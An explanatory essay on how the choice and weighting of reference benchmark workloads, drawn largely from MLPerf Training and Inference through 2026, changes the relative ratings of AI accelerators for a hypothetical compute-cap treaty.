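# Keeping reference benchmark workloads representative for rating AI accelerators

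## What a reference workload is and why the choice changes a chip's rating

AI accelerators are chips that run the arithmetic of neural networks, such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend chips. They differ in how fast they calculate, how much memory they carry, how quickly data moves in and out of that memory, and how well many of them work together. If two states agreed to cap or count the computing power they use for AI, and one ran mostly Nvidia chips while the other ran mostly Ascends, they would need a common scale for adding up both fleets. No such treaty exists as of December 2026, but published proposals for one count chips in H100-equivalents, meaning multiples of an Nvidia H100.

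A reference workload is a fixed, published task (a model, data, a quality target and rules) on which engineers time each chip. The chip's rating is its speed on the task, or on several such tasks combined, relative to that of a reference chip. Peak performance, the most operations per second a chip could perform on paper, would be easier to use because anyone can read it off a specification sheet, but computer engineers came to distrust that figure long ago. Smith (1988), in *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number*, thought its fallacies too well known to need discussion, and took the time a machine needs for a specified amount of work as the ultimate measure. The ratio between two chips' speeds changes with the task, sometimes enough to reverse their order, because different kinds of AI work place different demands on a chip.

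### How AI work loads a chip

During training, chips run large amounts of text or other data through a model and repeatedly adjust its weights, the numbers also called parameters. Inference is the use of the finished model. Training handles many tokens (word fragments) at once, so a chip can fetch a block of weights from memory and use it thousands of times before it needs the next block, which keeps its arithmetic units busy. Large models also train on many chips together, which puts heavy traffic on the links between them.

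*Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) contrasts the two phases of language model inference. In prefill, the chip reads the whole input in parallel, much as in training, and arithmetic is often the limit. In decode, it writes the output one token at a time and has to fetch the weights from memory again for each token. A rough calculation shows the size of the gap. A 16-bit weight takes two bytes, and the chip uses it for one multiplication and one addition per token, so decoding for a single user yields about one operation per byte fetched. Serving 50 users in one batch spreads each fetch over 50 tokens, which yields about 50 operations per byte. Prefilling a 1,000-token prompt yields about 1,000.

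Batching does not help with the KV cache, the stored intermediate results for text already read, because each user has a separate cache that grows in proportion to the length of the text. For Llama 3 70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters, *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) calculates a cache of 1.3 gigabytes per user at 4,000 tokens and 42.9 gigabytes at 128,000, compared with 140 gigabytes of weights. Fifty users at the longer length would need more than 2,100 gigabytes of cache, about fifteen times the size of the weights, and the chips would have to read all of it for every round of tokens. From a general account of memory traffic, *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (Singh, 2026) also derives that as context grows, operations per byte fall and the cache replaces the weights as the main source of traffic.

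The model's design also affects the rating. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token, whereas a mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. Mixtral 8×7B has 46.7 billion parameters but uses only 12.9 billion per token. The amount of arithmetic depends on the smaller number, but memory has to hold all the experts. In a large batch, different tokens go to different experts, so the chip has to fetch nearly all of them and does less computation per fetch. If the experts are on separate chips, tokens must also travel over the links between them. Ma and Patterson note that messages during decode are small and frequent, so delay on the links is a bigger problem than bandwidth.

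Reasoning models write out many intermediate thoughts before they answer, which means more decode and a bigger cache. Agents increase both further because they work over many rounds, calling tools such as a search engine or a code runner, and each round adds text to the context. *Lachesis* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) puts the peak context of agent work at 29 times that of an ordinary chatbot. In its simulation of an eight-GPU server with 128,000-token contexts, the memory was full while each decode step still took only 21–25% of the time allowed. Replacing half of each GPU's memory stacks with a much denser flash memory, at the same bandwidth per stack, gave at least four times the throughput of the better conventional server. So memory capacity, which operations per second don't measure, can determine how much work a server gets done. *MemExplorer* (2026) also finds that agents raise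 the demand for capacity sharply and for bandwidth only moderately. Agents also need less prefill than their long inputs suggest. In the coding-agent traffic that Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) published with several co-authors, more than 95% of the reusable input was already in the cache.

Most of these changes increase the demand for memory more than for arithmetic, but later ones may not. Ma and Patterson also list diffusion models, which produce all the tokens of a text at once and then refine them. These models increase the demand only for arithmetic.

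### The roofline

Williams, Waterman and Patterson (2009), in *Roofline*, reduced the contest between arithmetic and memory to one line:

attainable speed = min(peak performance, memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

A program is memory-bound if it performs so few operations on each byte it fetches that the arithmetic units sit idle until more data arrives. With more operations per byte, its speed rises in proportion until it reaches the chip's peak, where the program becomes compute-bound. A graph of speed against operations per byte looks like a roof, with a slope followed by a flat part. The corner where they meet, called the ridge point, marks the fewest operations per byte at which a program can reach the peak.

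The paper gives the example of two AMD processors with the same memory bandwidth. The newer one had slightly more than four times the peak performance of the older one, which moved the ridge point from 1.0 to 4.4 operations per byte. A program with one operation per byte or fewer gained nothing from the newer chip, despite its higher peak. Peak performance has also grown faster than memory bandwidth in AI chips. By Ma and Patterson's figures, the peak 64-bit performance of Nvidia's GPUs grew 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth grew 17-fold.

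For example, an invented AI chip, A, has a peak of 1,000 TFLOP/s (trillion operations per second) and a memory bandwidth of 3 terabytes per second. Another invented chip, B, has a peak of only 300 TFLOP/s but a bandwidth of 4 terabytes per second. On a task with 1,000 operations per byte, both chips reach their peaks, so A leads. On a task with 50 operations per byte, A's memory can supply data for only 150 TFLOP/s and B's for 200, so B leads. The chips are equally fast at 100 operations per byte. By the rough arithmetic above, the first task corresponds to reading a 1,000-token prompt and the second to writing replies for 50 users at once. The same chip may do both within the same second. Nvidia's H20 is a real chip like B. *EfficientAgent* (2026) reports that the related H800 has about seven times as much peak compute as the H20 for each byte that the link to the host computer can carry.

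Suppose a treaty allows each side the equivalent of 100,000 A chips. If the reference workload is the first task, each B chip counts as 0.3 of an A chip, so a side using B chips may have about 333,000 of them. If it is the second task, each B chip counts as 1.33 A chips, and the limit falls to 75,000.

The choice of measure has already changed a real estimate of computing capacity. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power behind AI, used to compare chips for inference mainly by operations per second. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced an index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold by that index, while its capacity in 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold. If a treaty had limited growth to threefold a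 year, capacity would have stayed within the limit when measured in 8-bit operations but far exceeded it by the index.

Timing chips is still useful because the roofline, which can be calculated from a formula and a specification sheet, is only an upper bound and leaves out memory capacity and the links between chips. How close a program gets to the bound also depends on software. On the older AMD processor, a poor mix of operations and missing code optimisations together cut the attainable peak from 17.6 to 2.2 billion operations per second. Timing captures all these effects, but it rates a chip and its software together, so a rating can rise with no change to the chip.

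MLPerf is the best-known attempt to time AI chips on whole tasks. It is a family of public benchmarks that chip makers and cloud companies run on their own systems, under rules that the industry consortium MLCommons now maintains. Its training tests record how long a system takes to train a model to a set quality, and its inference tests record how fast a system responds with a finished model. *ML Benchmark Design Challenges* (Mattson, 2019) showed that the same hardware got faster between the first two rounds of training results, six months apart, even though several of the quality targets had gone up.

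### Several tests, one number

No single task covers training, prefill, long-context decode and the rest, so a rating has to combine several tests. The usual method is the weighted geometric mean. One raises the chip's speed on each test to the power of that test's weight, with weights that add up to 1, and multiplies the results:

combined speed = (speed on test 1)^w₁ × (speed on test 2)^w₂ × …

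Fleming and Wallace (1986) made the case for the geometric mean in *How not to lie with statistics*, showing that ordinary averages of ratios lead to mistaken conclusions. For example, if the memory-bound task has 70% of the weight and chip A is the reference, chip B scores 1.33 on that task and 0.3 on the other. Its average is 1.02, slightly ahead of A. If B is the reference instead, A scores 0.75 and 3.33, and its average of about 1.5 puts it well ahead, so the choice of reference chip determines the winner. With the geometric mean, A leads by 17% whichever chip is the reference, because the reference chip's own speed cancels out of the ratio. Two states using the geometric mean would therefore not need to agree on a reference chip.

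The weights are another matter:

| What counts | Chip A | Chip B | One B chip, in A-equivalents | B chips allowed under a cap of 100,000 A-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute-bound task only | 1,000 | 300 | 0.30 | 333,000 |
| Both tasks, equal weights | 387 | 245 | 0.63 | 158,000 |
| Both tasks, 90% on the memory-bound one | 181 | 208 | 1.15 | 87,000 |
| Memory-bound task only | 150 | 200 | 1.33 | 75,000 |

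Only the weights differ between the two middle rows, yet the order of the chips reverses and the number of B chips allowed falls by almost half. The order reverses at a weight of about 81% on the memory-bound task. Parties therefore have as much reason to dispute the weights as the tests. A vendor usually wants its chip to score high, but a state under a cap would want its own chips to score low so that it could keep more of them. A state that owns B chips would argue for compute-bound tests, and one that owns A chips would argue for memory-bound tests.

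Even the choice of mean is disputed. Smith accepted that the geometric mean is consistent but called it "consistently wrong" because it does not track the time a machine takes. In his example, a computer that takes 1 second to run one program and 1,000 seconds to run another has the same geometric mean as one that takes 10 and 100 seconds, although the first takes about nine times as long in total. Mattson, then the chair of MLPerf, recommended the geometric mean in slides that contain a milder case. One invented system takes 3 and 4 minutes for two training tasks, and another takes 1 and 6 minutes. Both take 7 minutes in total, but their geometric means are 3.5 and 2.4.

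For averaging speeds, Smith recommended the weighted harmonic mean, which equals total work divided by total time when each weight is a test's share of the work. Under that rule, chip B overtakes chip A once the memory-bound task has 58% of the weight, compared with 81% under the geometric mean. At 70%, chip B therefore rates higher under the harmonic mean, while chip A rates higher under the geometric mean. Smith's argument is stronger where the shares of work are known and every test counts the same unit of work. A treaty might have to combine minutes of training with tokens per second of output. The geometric mean has a practical advantage there because units do not matter, but its weights do not correspond to anything measurable in a data centre.

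MLPerf avoids the problem by publishing no overall score. Mattson gave three reasons: a single number oversimplifies, some vendors submit results for only some of the tests, and different users care about different tests. A treaty could do the same only if it set a separate limit for each kind of work, because a single cap requires a single number.

### What "representative" means

Smith described benchmarking as modelling a real mix of jobs with a smaller set of programs, chosen so that every real job performs like at least one of them. This idea can be made exact for rating chips: a weighted set of workloads is representative of a body of work if, for any two chips in a given group, the ratio of their ratings is close to the ratio of their speeds on that work. The parties decide how close the ratios must be, preferably in writing.

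The definition requires only that the ratios be right, so a test can be far smaller than the work it represents. Whether a test is representative also depends on which chips are being compared. If every chip had peak and bandwidth in the same proportion as chip A, and equally good software and links, any test would be representative, even the peak figure on the specification sheet. A chip with 500 TFLOP/s and 1.5 terabytes per second, for example, would be half an A on both of the tasks above. Once a chip of type B was included, this would no longer hold, even if the tests and the work stayed the same. The work that chips actually do also differs from one owner to the next. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) finds that the ratio of arithmetic to memory bandwidth in agent inference varies substantially with the use, the model and the way the operator runs it. Workloads that represent a laboratory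 training large models may misrepresent a company serving coding agents, even if both are in the same country.

A test can have other good qualities without being representative. In *The Art of Building a Good Benchmark*, Huppler (2009), then chair of a council that sets database benchmarks, asked for tests that are relevant, repeatable, fair, verifiable and economical, and warned that these qualities have to be traded against one another. A test is reproducible if a second run gives the same result. Peak performance is perfectly reproducible because it is a fixed, published number. Results from training a real model vary by chance, so for its image tests MLPerf settled for five runs and a margin of 5%, within which 90% of runs on the same system should fall.

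Benchmarks that cost less to run are often less representative. DeepBench, an early test from Baidu, timed single operations and cost little to run, but Mattson, Cheng and colleagues judged in *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (2019) that it failed to reflect the complexity of real workloads. MLPerf chose to time whole training runs instead, which Mattson described in slides as expensive and highly variable but the "least bad choice".

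A reference workload should also be hard to game. SPEC (2016), the consortium behind the standard tests for ordinary processors, wants to permit reasonable tuning but rule out "super-tuning" that would not suit real applications. A secret test would be hard to tune for but could still time the wrong kind of work. A published test may start out representative and stop being so as vendors tune for it, because their chips get faster on the test but not on the real work.

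## MLPerf Training: how its tests were replaced, 2018 to 2026

MLPerf Training reports how many minutes each system takes to train a model. In its closed division, meant for comparing hardware, every submitter trains the same model. Submitters start from the reference implementation, the official code that defines the test, and rewrite it for their own chips. According to MLCommons' *MLPerf Training*, results come out about every six months, and the tests can change in each round. By v6.1, the round of November 2026, MLPerf had dropped every test from the first round in 2018, and the oldest of the seven in use was added in June 2024.

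### Which tests came and went

The table below lists the main tests. MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* gives the last round of each test dropped by mid-2025, and Mattson and colleagues (2019) describe the 2018 tests. Most later entries come from MLCommons' announcements. For example, Kanter (2021) announced that speech recognition and tumour segmentation would replace two translation tests, and *Congratulations to MLPerf Training on new benchmarks, results and power measurement* (Kanter, 2024) announced the tests for graph networks and fine-tuning. The v6.1 line-up comes from Nvidia (2026), the only chip maker with results on all seven tests. Dates with "mid" or "late" are estimates based on the half-yearly schedule of rounds. RetinaNet and DLRM-DCNv2 probably each entered in the round after an older test of the same task was dropped.

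| Test | Task | First round | Last round | Time in the suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NMT and Transformer | Translation | 2018 | v0.7 (2020) | about 2 years |
| SSD | Object detection | 2018 | v1.1 (late 2021) | about 3 years |
| MiniGo | Learning to play Go | 2018 | v2.1 (late 2022) | about 4 years |
| Mask R-CNN | Object detection | 2018 | v3.1 (late 2023) | about 5 years |
| ResNet-50 | Image classification | 2018 | v4.1 (Nov 2024) | about 6 years |
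| BERT | Language model | v0.7 (2020) | v5.0 (June 2025) | about 5 years |
| RNN-T | Speech recognition | v1.0 (June 2021) | v3.1 (late 2023) | about 2.5 years |
| 3D U-Net | Tumour segmentation | v1.0 (June 2021) | v4.0 (June 2024) | 3 years |
| RetinaNet | Object detection | v2.0 (mid-2022) | v5.1 (Nov 2025) | about 3.5 years |
| GPT-3 | Language model | 2022 | v4.1 (Nov 2024) | about 2 years |
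| DLRM-DCNv2 | Recommendation | v3.0 (mid-2023) | v6.0 (June 2026) | about 3 years |
| Stable Diffusion v2 | Image generation | 2023 | v5.0 (June 2025) | about 2 years |
| R-GAT | Graph network | v4.0 (June 2024) | v5.1 (Nov 2025) | 1.5 years |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Language model | v5.0 (June 2025) | v6.0 (June 2026) | 1 year |
| Llama 2 70B LoRA | Fine-tuning a language model | v4.0 (June 2024) | in v6.1 | 2.5 years so far |
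| Llama 3.1 8B | Small language model | v5.1 (Nov 2025) | in v6.1 | 1 year so far |
| FLUX.1 | Image generation | v5.1 (Nov 2025) | in v6.1 | 1 year so far |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Mixture-of-experts language model | v6.0 (June 2026) | in v6.1 | 5 months so far |
| gpt-oss 20B | Small mixture-of-experts model | v6.0 (June 2026) | in v6.1 | 5 months so far |
| Qwen3.5 397B GRPO | Reinforcement learning | v6.1 (Nov 2026) | in v6.1 | new |
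| DLRMv4 | Recommendation | v6.1 (Nov 2026) | in v6.1 | new |

MLPerf Training has dropped successive large language model tests after shorter periods of use. BERT lasted about five years, GPT-3 about two and Llama 3.1 405B about one. The trend is probably weaker than these figures suggest, because any test added in 2025 and already dropped must have been used only briefly. Llama 2 70B LoRA was added a year before Llama 3.1 405B and is still in use.

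A test's long stay in the suite does not show that it is still representative. Google introduced BERT in 2018, so the model was seven years old in its last round. Vendors also seem to lose interest in old tests. On systems with 64 chips, MLCommons found that the Stable Diffusion test ran 3.68 times as fast in v5.0 as in v3.1, about a year and a half earlier, while RetinaNet ran only 1.43 times as fast. MLCommons took such gaps as a sign that the industry was prioritizing newer workloads. If a treaty had used RetinaNet to compare new systems with old ones, the measured gain over that period would have been 43%, even though Stable Diffusion training became 268% faster.

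### From GPT-3 to Llama 3.1 405B

The GPT-3 test used the design of OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter language model from 2020. In July 2024 MLCommons received a proposal to replace it with a test based on Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta with 405 billion parameters, and set up a task force. The first results on the new test came out eleven months later.

MLCommons listed the model's architecture first among its reasons for the choice. GPT-3 lacked several features that had since become common, such as grouped-query attention, in which parts of the model share stored results to reduce the memory used by the KV cache. The task force also wanted a model that was widely used (the Llama family had more than 300 million downloads), had training documented by its makers, and was available to every submitter.

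MLCommons described Llama 3.1 405B as similar in architecture and scale to leading models, including GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. OpenAI and Anthropic have not published the designs of those two models, so that part of the comparison was a guess. MLCommons could point to Llama's similar scores on quality tests, but models with similar scores can load a chip quite differently, for instance if one is dense and the other is a mixture of experts.

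Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model. When MLCommons (2026) released the v6.0 results in June 2026, Shriya Rishab, a co-chair of the training group, said that all the major new generative models of the past two years had used sparse computation, often as a mixture of experts. That slightly overstates the trend, since Llama 3.1 itself came out in July 2024. But if Rishab is roughly right, the suite's largest test already had an outdated architecture when its first results appeared.

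The task force also had to decide which part of the training to time, because a full training run would cost far too much. For GPT-3, MLCommons had partly trained the model, saved its weights as a checkpoint, and had submitters continue from there until the model reached the target. The task force tried the same with Llama, using a checkpoint made after 32 billion tokens. The time that runs took to reach the target varied too much, probably because the model was still at a very early and unstable stage.

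So the task force started from Meta's finished model instead. But that model had nothing left to learn from the test's text, a cleaned-up collection of web pages. The task force therefore replaced the model's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Meta's tokenizer has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, while the replacement, taken from another model, Mixtral 8×22B, has 32,000. The model then had to adapt to text cut into unfamiliar pieces, and its error fell steadily enough to time.

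For rating chips, it hardly matters that nobody trains a model this way in practice, because the chip performs nearly the same arithmetic whether or not the model learns anything useful. The smaller vocabulary shortens only the model's last step, which scores every possible next token. That step uses 16,384 weights for each token in the vocabulary, so dropping about 96,000 tokens removes 1.6 billion of the model's 405 billion weights, or 0.4% of the arithmetic.

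The remaining rules were designed to limit the cost of running the test. Submitters run it three times and report the median, whereas the fine-tuning test requires ten runs. The task force fixed most training settings in advance, and submitters may not search for better ones. A median of three runs is less precise, but that is probably acceptable for a test this large.

### Cheaper tests for smaller systems

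Each submission on Llama 3.1 405B needed at least 256 GPUs. Companies with less hardware had long used the BERT test because it ran on a single node, meaning one server with a handful of chips. But BERT has only 340 million parameters, and its test used sequences of 512 tokens. MLCommons judged it significantly outdated and looked for a newer model that would still fit on one node.

The replacement, Llama 3.1 8B, is about 24 times the size of BERT, and its test uses sequences 16 times as long. The test shares most of its code with the 405B test, which saved submitters work. Training starts from random weights, so nobody has to download a checkpoint, and the model keeps its own tokenizer. Submitters may adjust three settings, including the batch size, but their models must learn at a rate consistent with reference runs that MLCommons publishes. The test drew 15% more submissions than BERT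 had, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf AI Training v5.1 Results*.

MLCommons called the small model a good proxy for larger models and larger clusters. The claim is reasonable for larger models, since the 8B and 405B versions have much the same design. It is weaker for larger clusters, because a test on one node puts no load on the links between servers, and 60% of the systems in v6.0 had more than one node.

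In June 2026 MLCommons added gpt-oss 20B, a similarly small test for mixture-of-experts models. The model has 21 billion parameters, uses 3.6 billion of them per token, and can train on one server with eight GPUs. The main difficulty was random variation between runs. In MLCommons's example, one run needs 170,000 text samples to reach the target and another needs 250,000. At first the standard deviation between runs was about 15% of the mean, which would hide most real differences between chips. The task force got it below 5% by always checking progress on the same 1,024 samples, changing a setting that steadies the weight updates, and fixing how submitters draw the random starting weights. Each submitter also has to do ten runs. If the runs are independent, averaging them reduces a 5% spread to about 1.6%.

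Some evidence suggests that the small test, gpt-oss 20B, is a poor guide to the large one, DeepSeek-V3. For v6.0, Nvidia rewrote its software so that its GPUs accessed memory less often and no longer had to wait for instructions from the CPU. These changes made gpt-oss 20B 93% faster, but DeepSeek-V3 only a little more than 8% faster. Overheads apparently took up much of the small test's running time, but they matter far less in a large model. A vendor with identical chips that had not done this work would trail Nvidia by much more on gpt-oss 20B than on DeepSeek-V3.

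### DeepSeek-V3 and the warm start

In June 2026, MLCommons added DeepSeek-V3 as its large mixture-of-experts test. The model, which the Chinese company DeepSeek published in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them per token. In a mixture-of-experts model, a component called the router picks the experts for each token. If it sends too many tokens to a few experts, the chips that hold them fall behind and the others have to wait. To prevent this, DeepSeek gives each expert a bias, a number that makes the router less likely to choose the expert when it is overloaded and more likely when it is underused.

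MLCommons started from DeepSeek's published weights but used the Llama tokenizer, so the router received unfamiliar tokens and distributed them unevenly among the model's experts. The remedy for this imbalance takes time to work. In real training the imbalance lasts for only a small part of the run, but it lasted for about half of the test run because the test covers such a short stretch of training.

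This could change a system's rating. Suppose two systems are equally fast when the experts have equal loads, but one has slower links, so its unbalanced steps take 50% longer. If half of the benchmark's steps are unbalanced, that system needs 25% more time and is rated 0.8 relative to the other. In real training, where nearly all steps are balanced, the two would be almost equal.

The task force responded with a warm start. It trained the published weights with the new tokenizer for 50 steps, until the experts' loads were close to those with the original tokenizer, and had submitters start from the result. The loads are now balanced for more than 98% of the run. In the invented example, the slower system would need only about 1% more time. Submitters also may not relieve overloaded chips by limiting how many tokens an expert accepts.

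The gpt-oss 20B test has no such correction. It starts from random weights, so its router is untrained, and MLCommons presents this as a simplification. The objection to the first version of the DeepSeek-V3 test may well apply here too, though the gpt-oss test runs for far more steps and may spend a smaller share of them with unbalanced routing.

MLCommons' description of DeepSeek-V3 apparently lists the wrong number of routed experts, the ones the router chooses among. It lists 160 in each layer, but DeepSeek's own design has 256. The description also spreads the experts evenly over 64 GPUs, which works with 256 (four per GPU) but not with 160. The figure may come from the earlier DeepSeek-V2, which did have 160. The error probably doesn't affect results, because the published weights already contain the right number. In a treaty annex, though, a mistake like this could start a dispute over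 which text was binding.

The task force also set a minimum batch of 15,360 sequences. The batch is the amount of text a system processes before each update of the weights. With 4,096 tokens per sequence, the minimum comes to about 63 million tokens. Efficiency was not the reason, since the task force's own trials ran efficiently with batches as small as 512. MLCommons chose the number because DeepSeek's batches had peaked at 15,360, and because a floor stops submitters from setting records with tiny batches that nobody would use in production. It also needed training to stay stable with larger batches, so it tied the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) to the batch:

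learning rate = 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ × √(batch size / 16,384)

The floor on batch size affects how chips compare. All the chips must combine their results at every update, and with a batch of 512 they would do so 30 times as often for the same amount of text. The rating would then depend more on the links between chips and less on their arithmetic units.

### What reinforcement learning adds

The new language test in v6.1 trains Qwen3.5 397B, an open mixture-of-experts model from the Chinese company Alibaba, using Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own training material by attempting tasks. A checker scores each attempt, and training makes successful attempts more likely. Laboratories use this method after pretraining to teach models to reason and to act as agents. All the other language tests in v6.1 train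 a model on text that people have already collected.

In GRPO the model writes a group of answers to the same question. The checker gives each answer a reward, and a formula compares it with the rest of the group:

advantage of an answer = (its reward − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation

If one of four answers is right and gets a reward of 1 while the others get 0, the right answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the right answer's tokens more likely and the wrong answers' tokens less likely. The updated model writes the next group of answers.

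Writing the answers is memory-bound decode, while updating the weights is mostly compute-bound, so a chip's rating depends on how its time is split between them. The invented chips A and B from above have speeds of 150 and 200 on the memory-bound task and 1,000 and 300 on the compute-bound one. If chip A spends half its time writing answers and half updating weights, chip B takes 0.5 × 150/200 + 0.5 × 1,000/300 ≈ 2.04 times as long, so it counts as 0.49 of chip A. If writing takes up 80% of A's time, B counts as 0.79. B is faster only when writing takes up more than about 90% of A's time.

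This division can change during a single run. In a GRPO run on a smaller Qwen3.5 model with 35 billion parameters, Nvidia saw the average answer shrink from about 5,500 tokens to about 2,500 within 100 steps, as the model learned to reason more briefly. A test that covered only the beginning of such a run would give more weight to memory than one that covered the end.

The rules on timing also matter. If the chips that update the weights wait for fresh answers at every step, many sit idle. SemiAnalysis, a firm that analyses the chip industry, explains that developers therefore let the two stages run at different speeds. They limit how old the answers may get, because answers from an outdated version of the model teach it less. With Llama 3.1 8B on 16 GPUs, Nvidia processed 1,581 tokens per second per GPU when the stages kept in step and 2,478 when the answers could lag by one step, 57% more.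 If a reference workload left this choice open, its results would reflect the submitters' software settings as well as their chips.

MLCommons was slow to bring reinforcement learning into the language tests. The suite had a reinforcement-learning test from the start, MiniGo, in which a program learned the board game Go, but MLCommons dropped it after v2.1 in late 2022. In 2023 a task force looking for a way to test fine-tuning considered reinforcement learning from human feedback. MLCommons reports that it chose LoRA instead, a method that freezes the model and trains only small added matrices, because LoRA needs less computation and is simpler. A list of reference code from December 2025 shows that MLCommons was by then working on a test called "llm_reasoning", which probably became the GRPO test. The suite had no reinforcement-learning test for about four years, during which the method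 became a standard part of building language models.

### How much a two-minute run can show

The fastest DeepSeek-V3 run in v6.0 took 2.02 minutes. NVIDIA's *Fastest, Largest, Strongest* credits it to the cloud company CoreWeave, which used 8,192 GPUs. Fine-tuning Llama 2 70B took 24 seconds on 512 GPUs. Real training runs for the largest models take months.

By a rough calculation, the DeepSeek-V3 test covers only a small part of the model's training. In v6.1, a system with 1,024 of Nvidia's GB300 GPUs finished the test in 8.03 minutes. If each GPU processed 6,338 tokens per second, the speed Nvidia reports for this model on the same kind of chip, the run covered about 3 billion tokens and 50 weight updates. DeepSeek trained the original on 14.8 trillion tokens, nearly 5,000 times as many.

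MLCommons defends short runs because they cost less. Rishab described the gpt-oss test as "a representative sliver of end-to-end training" that lowers the expense without lowering the quality. This is a good argument for most purposes, because training repeats the same step, so 50 typical steps can show how fast a chip is about as well as a million. The steps must be typical, which is why the warm start mattered so much. Short runs also make it affordable to repeat the test.

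A test that covers only a small part of a training run misses whatever happens rarely or late. Over months, chips fail, and the operator has to stop the run and go back to saved weights. A chip that failed twice as often as its rival would score little or no worse on a two-minute test.

Speed per chip also falls as the cluster grows. CoreWeave's run used eight times as many GPUs as the 8.03-minute run but was only four times as fast, so speed per GPU was about half. Newer software in the later round explains part of the gap. The newer Vera Rubin system lost much less speed per chip over a smaller range. Koparkar (2026), in *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*, reports that going from 256 to 1,024 GPUs cut the time from 16 minutes to about four. MLPerf lets submitters choose the size of their systems. To rate performance per chip, a treaty would have to fix the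 number of chips, or at least compare systems of equal size.

Sequence length is harder to defend in the long run. The DeepSeek-V3 test uses 4,096 tokens per sequence, as DeepSeek did for most of its pretraining before it extended the model to longer texts. But attention, which relates each token to all the earlier ones, takes more work per token as the text gets longer, while the rest of the work per token stays the same. For a dense model with the dimensions of Llama 3.1 405B, attention adds about 2% to the other arithmetic at 4,096 tokens, 4% at 8,192 and 67% at 131,072. If laboratories do more of their training on long documents and long agent sessions, a chip that handles attention badly will look better on the test than it is in use.

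Outsiders cannot check how much of this applies to the leading laboratories, which keep their designs and training methods secret. MLCommons needs a model that every submitter can download, so it has to assume that open models place roughly the same demands on chips as secret ones. The move to mixture-of-experts tests probably brought the suite closer to current practice, but nobody has published a comparison that would show whether it did.

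The results of v6.1 do show how much the choice of test matters, even for two chips from the same company. Nvidia compared Vera Rubin with GB300 at equal numbers of GPUs:

| Test | Speed of one Vera Rubin GPU, in GB300s | Vera Rubin GPUs allowed under a cap of 100,000 GB300s |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.0 | 50,000 |
| gpt-oss 20B, Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6 | 62,500 |
| Llama 2 70B LoRA, FLUX.1 | 1.5 | 66,700 |
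| Qwen3.5 397B GRPO, DLRMv4 | 1.4 | 71,400 |
| All seven, geometric mean with equal weights | 1.56 | 64,100 |

Some of the spread may come from scale, since the DeepSeek-V3 comparison used 1,024 GPUs and the others used between 64 and 128. Even so, the number of chips allowed would differ by more than 40% between the most and least favourable tests. Removing DeepSeek-V3 from the average would lower the rating from 1.56 to 1.50 and allow about 2,700 more GPUs.

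Chips from different makers probably differ more than this, but MLPerf Training provides less evidence about them. Google (2026) published ten results in v6.1, on its own Ironwood TPUs and on Nvidia's GPUs. Huawei was not among the 24 organisations that submitted results in v6.0.

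## MLPerf Inference: adding long context, reasoning and mixture-of-experts models

The 2020 language test in MLPerf Inference only required a model to mark the answer to a question in a short passage. By 2025, one of the suite's tests required a model to write thousands of tokens of reasoning. These tasks place such different demands on a chip that each new test could change how chips compare.

### How an inference test is built

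Each test fixes a model, a dataset and an accuracy floor. *MLPerf Inference Benchmark* (Reddi, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) set the floor for most models at 99% of the accuracy that the reference model reaches with 32-bit numbers. Submitters may store the weights in fewer bits, but they may not retrain the model or remove parts of it. The floor therefore limits how far a vendor can cut memory traffic. In the April 2026 round, v6.0, AMD used 4-bit weights, which take about a quarter of the space of 16-bit weights.

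The scenario determines how requests arrive and how the system is scored. In the offline scenario, the system has all the requests from the start, may process them in any order, and is scored on throughput. In the server scenario, requests arrive at random intervals, as on a public website, and the score is the highest throughput at which the system meets two latency limits. One limit applies to the time to the first token, and the other to the average time for each later token. In most of the language tests, 99% of requests must meet both. The interactive scenario, which MLCommons introduced in v5.0 (April 2025), works the same way with tighter limits.

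MLCommons based its first latency limits for Llama 2 70B, an open chat model from Meta, on reading speed. At 200 milliseconds per token, text appears at about 240 words per minute, roughly the pace of an average reader. In late 2024, MLCommons concluded from user surveys and data from services such as ChatGPT that a smooth experience takes 20 to 50 tokens per second. It set the interactive limit at 40 milliseconds per token, or 25 tokens per second. The limits also depend on how fast hardware can run the model. Llama 3.1 405B is allowed 6 seconds for the first token and 175 milliseconds for each later token because a model of that size is slow with long inputs.

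| Test | Tokens read, on average | Tokens written, on average | Server limits (first token, each later token) | Interactive limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | at most 1,024 | 294 | 2 s, 200 ms | 0.45 s, 40 ms |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 9,400 | 680 | 6 s, 175 ms | none in its first round |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 778 | 73 | 2 s, 100 ms | 0.5 s, 30 ms |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 800 | 3,880 | 2 s, 80 ms | 1.5 s, 15 ms |
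| GPT-OSS 120B | 5,000 | 1,250 | 3 s, 80 ms | 2 s, 15 ms |

### Why a tighter limit can reorder chips

Serving more users in one batch raises throughput but can make each step longer, so a latency limit caps the batch size. The limit also sets a minimum memory bandwidth, because the chip must fetch the weights at least once per step.

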